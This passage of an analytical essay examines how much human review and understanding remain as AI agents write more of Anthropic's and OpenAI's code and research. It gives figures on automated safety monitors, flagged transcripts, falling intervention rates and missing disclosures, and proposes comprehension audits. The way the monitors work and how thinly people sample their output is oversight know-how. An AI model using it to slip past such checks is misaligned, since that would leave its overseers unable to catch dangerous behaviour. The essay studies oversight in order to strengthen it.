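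Adding an automated reviewer doesn't remove the human one, so the more important date is when most code stopped needing a person's approval. Anthropic now requires human review only for its riskier code, but hasn't said when that began. One clue is a July 2026 description of the steps by which companies adopt AI, written by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic at the third step and moving towards the fourth. At the third, as Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, people manage by exception, stepping in only when something seems wrong. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself.

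Anthropic's September figures show roughly how rare those exceptions are in its safety monitoring. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies a total of 50–100 million a week. A person therefore sees about one in every one to two million transcripts through this route.

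These 50 cases are only part of human oversight, because engineers see many other transcripts in their own work. But Anthropic gives no number for any other human reading. Like OpenAI's alerts, the 50 cases concern dangerous behaviour rather than bad research.

Anthropic's dates are too coarse to show the order of events. Between February and August 2026, Claude went from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it, human review became a bottleneck, and Anthropic described relaxing that review. Relaxed review might be a result of the rise in output, or it might have caused the later part of that rise, as in the reverse-order model. Monthly figures would probably show which explanation is right.

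### Better work or less checking

For a year, Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, even on the most open-ended tasks. Over the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate on those tasks rose from 26% to 76%. The company concludes that Claude writes code that works.

The two trends are not fully independent, because a session counts as a success only if a Claude judge finds that it needed no corrections. Fewer corrections could therefore raise the success rate even if the work were no better.

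Suppose 40 of every 100 sessions contain an error, and staff notice and correct 30 of them. A year later they correct only 10 per 100 sessions. The table shows two ways this could happen, assuming the judge misses the same errors as the staff.

| | Sessions with an error | Corrected | Missed | Counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Later, if the work is better | 13 | 10 | 3 | 90 |
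| Later, if people check less | 40 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

The last two rows would have identical published measures, but ten times as many errors would get through in the last row. An expert who carefully re-examined a few dozen of the uncorrected sessions could probably tell the two cases apart.

Some of the improvement is real. As a test, Anthropic has each new Claude model speed up the code that trains a small AI model, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The result doesn't depend on whether anybody corrected the model along the way.

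But that test has a fixed goal, and people's contribution matters more when the goal is vague. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and had its models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Attentive people still seem to have a lot to add to open-ended research, so the research will suffer if they intervene less because they have stopped paying attention.

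OpenAI's measure of success is better because it counts only tasks whose outcome the company can determine. By this measure, its agents succeeded more often in July than in January across several levels of difficulty. But the measure excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes, which are the ones where somebody most needs to understand the work. Researchers intervened in over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks, so they were still steering many of the longer ones. That figure pools six months of data, so it doesn't show whether they were steering less by the end.

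Bodkin and colleagues consider intervention rates the closest published proxy for understanding, but not a good one. A researcher may intervene by correcting a mistake they found while reading the code, which requires understanding it, or by telling the agent to try again after the program crashed, which doesn't.

### What the laboratories don't publish

OpenAI's report gives no figures for human review, although Fortune (2026) called it unusually granular. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no frontier laboratory has published measures, such as review rates, that indicate how well people understand agents' output. The laboratories' statements come close to some of these measures.

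| Measure | Closest published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Google says that engineers approve its AI-generated code, which is 75% of its new code | How many changes somebody other than the author reviews |
| Substantive review | Anthropic reports substantive comments on 54% of pull requests | The share from people, since most seem to come from AI |
| Review hours and queues | Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck | Hours, waiting times and dates |
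| Changes to review rules | Clinton describes Anthropic's | When each took effect and how much code it covered |
| Comprehension | None | Any test of what staff can explain unaided |

Outsiders can do little about these gaps. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators and give them access similar to its own risk assessment teams', and OpenAI has made a similar commitment. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither commitment includes testing what people understand.

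Some measures would need little new work, because both companies already count successes and interventions in transcripts of staff working with agents. Bodkin and colleagues suggest using the same transcripts to measure how specific people's instructions are, how far they probe what an agent did, and how often and for how long they inspect its output. Nobody has piloted most of these measures. A stable score wouldn't prove that people understood the work, so a laboratory would have to compare the scores with comprehension audits.

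The best single measure for distinguishing the proportional and delayed accounts would be the share of newly approved work that the responsible people can explain without AI help, recorded monthly alongside output. If the share starts at 80% and output then doubles, the share should fall to about 40% on the proportional account and stay near 80% on the delayed account. Testing about 23 randomly chosen contributions from before the doubling and 23 from after it would give a laboratory an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level. To learn why understanding fell, the laboratory would also need records of review hours.

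It is too late to get a baseline for how well Anthropic's engineers understand its code, because output has already grown eightfold and nobody can now test what they understood in 2025. The best substitute is the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code for each month since 2024. Anthropic has already charted code per person for every quarter since 2021 and probably has the review records to compare with it. A laboratory that began testing now may still be able to get a baseline for research decisions before AI takes them over, because people still make most of them.
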